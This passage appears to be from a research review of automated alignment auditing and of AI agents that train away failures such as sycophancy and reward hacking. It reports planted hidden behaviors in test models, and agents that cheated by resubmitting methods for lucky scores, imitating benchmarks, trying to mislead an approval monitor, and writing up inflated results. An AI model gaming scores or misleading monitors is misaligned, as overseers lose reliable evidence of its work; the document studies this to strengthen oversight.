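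Somebody writing tests for this edit would probably have checked nearby facts, such as the capitals of other countries, but would have been much less likely to check whether the edited model described actors as Soviet politicians. The model that wrote the hypotheses didn't have to predict this error, because it appeared in the answers. Each hypothesis cost about nine cents to write and test, so covering all 200 groups cost around $18.

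None of the 135 hypotheses about personality and values passed for the model that was made to forget Harry Potter, which is reassuring about false alarms. But what the method finds depends heavily on the prompts. When given unfinished texts to continue, the model turned out to have become vaguer and less accurate about matters unrelated to Harry Potter, and a researcher who used only the personality prompts would have missed this. The method also looks at typical answers, so it could easily overlook a change that appears in one answer in thousands, as the goblin habit may have done at first.

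Comparing two models' internal activity can help choose which prompts to test. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two still differ. They had trained one suspect model to quote Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, and their method ranked a group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts first out of 518.

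The method did much worse on DeepSeek-7B, a publicly released model that the researchers tested for political censorship, where no relevant group ranked in the top ten. The researchers had also manually added a few groups close to the planted triggers. The method produces only a ranked list of prompts, and a person has to work out what the top prompts have in common.

### Explaining a behavior that someone has noticed

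Models seem to be much better at proposing a cause once they have a description of the behavior. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took four cases of odd model behavior from an earlier study, which had looked for the causes using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. They described each behavior without its cause and asked two Claude models for their five best explanations, ten times each. Both models had finished training before the earlier study came out.

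| Behavior | Cause reported in the earlier study | Opus 4.1: first guess / first three | Opus 4.5: first guess / first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Gives the right answer while ignoring a faulty calculator | It had already worked out the answer itself | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
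| Completes a rhyming couplet | It picks the rhyme before writing the line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Keeps repeating a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicts | It had memorized a wrong answer in training | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

Overall, the reported cause was the first guess in 57 of 80 attempts (71%) and among the first three in 74 (93%). Karvonen and colleagues expect that leading models will rarely fail to come up with a roughly correct cause for an odd behavior in 10 to 100 guesses. If they are right, identifying the correct guess is a more useful skill than generating guesses.

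Four cases are too few to establish this. They were also published successes, so each had a cause that somebody could find and explain. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced the details they included. Still, the result fits well with AuditBench, where the auditor struggled because it didn't know which behavior to explain. In these four cases, the researchers had already chosen the behavior.

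Karvonen and colleagues also built CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviors and tests possible causes by editing prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The investigating model proposed that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", were misleading. When it changed them to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

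An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2, so testing several guesses is affordable. But it can only reveal causes in the prompt. In the goblin case, editing the prompt could have pointed to the Nerdy personality but not to the reward that had produced the habit.

Deciding which behaviors were worth explaining took more manual effort than any other part of the system. A model read the responses and rated how unexpected they were. When it had only written criteria, it kept flagging behaviors that were dull or too similar to one another. The researchers rewrote its instructions many times after reading what it had flagged, and collected 185 examples for it to learn from. The model could then apply their sense of what was surprising to thousands of conversations.

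### Whether to score auditors at all

AuditBench carries out part of a proposal that Marks, an Anthropic researcher and one of its co-authors, made seven months earlier. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, August 2025) argued that auditing research needs a shared measure of progress. Someone who designs a new model architecture can check whether it predicts text better than the last one. Researchers looking for hidden faults in models have no such measure, so they argue about which methods work and rely on the opinions of a few prominent people. Marks suggested that their job should be to build tools that help auditing agents find more of the known answers on a standard set of tests.

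Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied below the post that a numbers-go-up science is a contradiction in terms. He thinks great science comes from new concepts, and nobody can use a score to compare these with the concepts they replace. Before Darwin, biologists couldn't have listed the problems that the theory of evolution would solve, because that would have been about as hard as inventing the theory. Ngo also wants young researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and fears that they will instead work to improve a probably bad measure that somebody else designed.

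Marks answered that a real insight should let people solve a problem that nobody could solve before. For example, physicists in 1945 proved they understood the atom by producing a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists had thought possible. Marks thinks Ngo's argument would count against setting researchers any concrete problem, whether or not it comes with a score. He agrees that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", but he was proposing a particular metric and wanted to hear what was wrong with it.

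AuditBench offers some support for Marks. Several tools looked useful when researchers examined their results separately, and only the auditor's scores showed that it did no better with them. Without a common test, researchers might have kept improving tools that didn't help.

Ngo's objection is stronger for failures that nobody has thought of. AuditBench scores auditors against known answers, so an auditor would get no credit for noticing a new kind of fault or for seeing that two familiar faults were really one. A rising score therefore shows that models are getting better at recovering ideas that people have already had. That is useful, since most faults in new models are probably variations on old ones, but it is weak evidence that models can find new kinds of fault.

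Fabien Roger, who also commented on the post, cared less about small gains in the score. He expected a given method to find a given planted behavior either almost always or almost never, and thought that most of the difficulty and value lay in building good test models. Some of AuditBench's results fit this pattern. On the model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the auditor's success rose from 1 of 16 audits to 15 of 16 with the best tools, a jump that is obscured when results are averaged over 14 behaviors.

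### Whether planted behaviors resemble real ones

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, supported Marks's proposal but worried that the test models would differ too much from the ones he fears. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so an auditor can often uncover those aims just by trying different prompts. He doesn't expect this to work on a much more capable model that is deliberately hiding something. Marks agreed that good test models are hard to make. He estimated that an earlier one had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thought he could now make another in 1.5 to 3 months.

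Later experiments show that the way researchers plant a behavior strongly affects how easily it can be found. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk would show it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise. This suggests that the usual planted behaviors are too easy to find.

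Careless planting can also make a behavior harder to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training often damages a model's ability to hold a normal conversation or write natural reasoning. When the researchers reexamined 19 of the small models with quirks, one common tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A low score on a planted behavior might reflect a damaged model as well as a weak auditor, so it is hard to say whether a test like AuditBench overestimates or underestimates auditors' ability.

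Karvonen and colleagues found the clearest sign of a gap between planted and natural behaviors. They tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, all of which had helped to find planted behaviors. The task was to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a natural behavior. None of the tools helped, across two target models and predictors from three companies. A planted quirk often shows up as something out of place, such as thoughts of AI regulation during a chat about cooking. In the natural cases, the cause was already in the conversation, and the tools almost never showed how it was connected to the behavior. The comparison isn't exact, because this task was to predict the effect of a change, not to find a hidden behavior.

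Marks had foreseen this problem in his post and called it pretty scary to rely on planted behaviors alone. He suggested also testing auditors on models that companies had already released, to see whether they find the faults that people discovered later. For example, an auditor could examine the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, and researchers could check whether the auditor reports the model's sycophancy.

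Such a test would use a real fault, but one that is already public. A current model was probably trained on text about GPT-4o's sycophancy and could name it without examining anything. Researchers could use an older model as the auditor, as Karvonen and colleagues did for their four cases, but they would then learn little about what the newest models can do. To test those, they would need faults that people have found but not yet published, and mostly only the companies have them.

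## Automated alignment researchers given ten failures to fix

Once a test can score a failure, AI agents can search for training methods that improve the score. The choice of tests can therefore determine both which failures get noticed and which get fixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce in this way. The agents made progress on all ten, but people had picked the failures and the tests.

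### How the agents worked

For each failure, four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known fixes. Five Opus 4.8 agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a training method, described it in a short paper without results, and submitted its code to a monitor for approval. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could read.

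To reduce sycophancy, for example, an agent might ask the model for the capital of Australia and then reply, "Are you sure? I think it's Sydney." The agent would collect one response that sticks with Canberra and one that switches to Sydney, and train the model to prefer the first.

The rules barred agents from training the small model on text that they or any larger model had written. Otherwise an agent could have written thousands of honest answers for the small model to copy, and the experiment would have shown little about the agent's ability to find a method. Agents also couldn't use benchmark data; they knew the names of the target benchmarks but never saw the test questions.

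Each failure had three to five such benchmarks. For a benchmark $b$ with a perfect score of 1, the agents' progress was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfection that they closed:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops sharply when any one share is low. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it closes none of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is zero. A failure with no benchmark doesn't affect the geometric mean, so an agent can ignore it or make it worse without lowering its score.

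### What improved

| Failure | Behavior the researchers wanted to reduce | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | Saying under pressure what the model knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool results | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with harmful requests that come in disguise | 67% |
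| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

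Chen and colleagues checked in three ways whether the improvements extended beyond the benchmarks the agents had worked on. On another benchmark that the agents didn't know about, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The improvements also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri conversations of one, three and five turns, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

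This was partly because the researchers chose several different benchmarks. When they had agents optimize for only one, the improvement didn't generalize. But all three checks tested for the same behavior in new settings, so they reveal little about related behaviors. Chen and colleagues distinguish lying under pressure from lying on instruction and deliberately tested only the first, so the 82% doesn't show that the model would refuse an instruction to lie.

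Scores for following instructions also fell with the winning methods in all ten cases, which is unlikely to be chance. In five of them, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced scores for math, general knowledge or following instructions, but the samples were so small that only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points would reliably have disqualified a method.

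This side effect was found because someone had included a test for it. Other side effects, including changes in other alignment failures, could have gone unnoticed because the main experiments addressed one failure at a time. Pope and colleagues' method for comparing two models could be used to look for such changes without a list of behaviors to test for.

### Human ideas for the same failures

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with AI safety experience for training ideas. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing scores and the people could not. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

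In another experiment, 30 teams of agents started from a human idea and 30 chose their own starting point. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that once the target is fixed, agents need little help deciding how to pursue it. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both groups had read the same literature.

The agents often followed published work closely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as an earlier paper had done. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge model rated as novel, the novelty scores of the winning methods rose above those of the human ideas. In Petri conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

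### Why these ten failures

Chen and colleagues chose failures that were widely studied, that a deployed model might plausibly show, and that had several usable benchmarks. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from every candidate benchmark to check that its labels were right and that it elicited the behavior.

They then needed a small model that clearly had the failure. They didn't use a model for a failure if it already scored 0.9 or higher on any of that failure's benchmarks, because that left too little room for improvement. On a benchmark that measures how often a model behaves well, this rule excludes any model that misbehaves in 10% of cases or fewer. That makes sense for an experiment that has to measure progress quickly, but it also excludes rare failures.

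Choosing the ten failures took little foresight, and a model that could search the literature would probably have produced a similar list. The more important choices came earlier, when other researchers decided which failures to build benchmarks for. Sycophancy had several benchmarks by 2026. The goblin habit was an unlikely subject for a benchmark, and Anthropic had no test that mixed signs that the internet was real with signs that it was simulated until its models had broken into real systems.

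The same limit applies to an experiment on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, aiming to improve its results on Petri audits of the ten failures. Its best solution used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 optimized directly for these audits, which may have inflated its result. Chen and colleagues also note that they measured only the ten failures, so the finding "does not directly apply to overall alignment".

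*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already presented an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias, also starting from problems that people had named. If such agents become routine, failures with good benchmarks will be worked on quickly and cheaply. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Failures without good benchmarks will still have to wait for somebody to write a test. In an April 2026 report on an earlier group of automated researchers, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting.

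In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) also separates designing benchmarks from running experiments on them, and thinks the design is often the hardest part. Agents can learn from a rising score whether an experiment worked, but it's much less clear how they could learn whether they had chosen a better thing to measure. He argues that if experiments are automated first, specifying good targets becomes more urgent.

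Chen and colleagues suggest two ways models could help with this. A model could turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, which is close to what Bloom does. Researchers could also train a model to forecast the failures of the next generation of AI systems from the training setup, capabilities and past failures of earlier ones. It would learn from the known failures of past generations. For instance, researchers could give the forecaster only what they knew before GPT-5.1 and check whether it predicted calculator hacking. A forecaster that did well could suggest which behaviors to test for, though it might be better at predicting variations on old failures than new kinds.

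### Cheating on the score

Agents can also cheat when the target is fixed. Chen and colleagues had models review the records of all 1,601 attempts, and excluded the 39 (2.4%) in which the models found cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the reviewing models may have missed some cases.

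### Whether agents choose good questions

The agents in the August study did not have to decide which failure was worth working on. Two other studies from 2026 tested agents on more open-ended research, but people still set the initial task.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how to control a language model's personas, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model has seen before. The researchers who wrote the two papers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, and computing power for experiments. The same researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

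The agents did the engineering without help, and the authors judged the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. The agents were much worse at deciding what to do next. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to build the detector, concluded that no such detector could exist, and wrote a paper saying so.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. But the reviewers listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This failure to prioritize is the study's most relevant evidence for the choice of tests, because an agent that can't tell which flaw ruins its own paper may also struggle to tell which of 500 possible misbehaviors deserves a test.

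Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A second run on the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same problems.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on a narrower task. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their methods with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. At similar training times, Sol's method achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs to get a lucky score, which was also the most common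 form of cheating in the August study. Both write-ups made the results look better than they were.

Newer models that had probably learned about the technique in training still didn't match the paper's result, which suggests that models have trouble carrying out ideas, not just coming up with them.

| Study | What people chose | What agents chose |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The ten failures, the benchmarks and the rules | Training methods and data |
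| Kirgis and colleagues | The research question and the budget | Hypotheses, experiments and data |
| Owen and Bye | The goal and the technique to beat | A new training technique |

The poor results in the last two studies are therefore weak evidence about whether agents can choose a question. A person can be good at spotting important problems and bad at solving them, and so may a model. The agents' success in the August study doesn't show that they can choose well either. Planning a research project is closer to choosing a question, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on everyday tasks that included it. The leading models averaged 65%, but that average also covers tasks such as graphic design.

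### Reasons to keep the target fixed

People may also choose the target deliberately, regardless of what agents can do. Chen and colleagues chose known failures partly because research on fixing them is comparatively safe to automate. They could check a claimed improvement against an established benchmark without trusting the agent's account. On a task with no clear measure of success, human reviewers might miss an agent's mistakes.

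An agent that chose its own goal could pick one it was likely to reach, even without meaning to cheat. The agent that couldn't build a detector did something similar when it argued instead that one was impossible. Its reviewer could object because he knew the original question. If the agent had chosen the question after seeing its results, the same paper might have looked like a success.

This is a good reason to set the target before the work starts and to prevent the agent that does the work from changing it. It's a weaker reason for having people think of every target. One model could propose new failures and tests, people could approve some of them, and other agents could try to improve the scores. The researchers would still have a fixed measure to check the agents' work against, and the list could include failures that have no benchmark yet.
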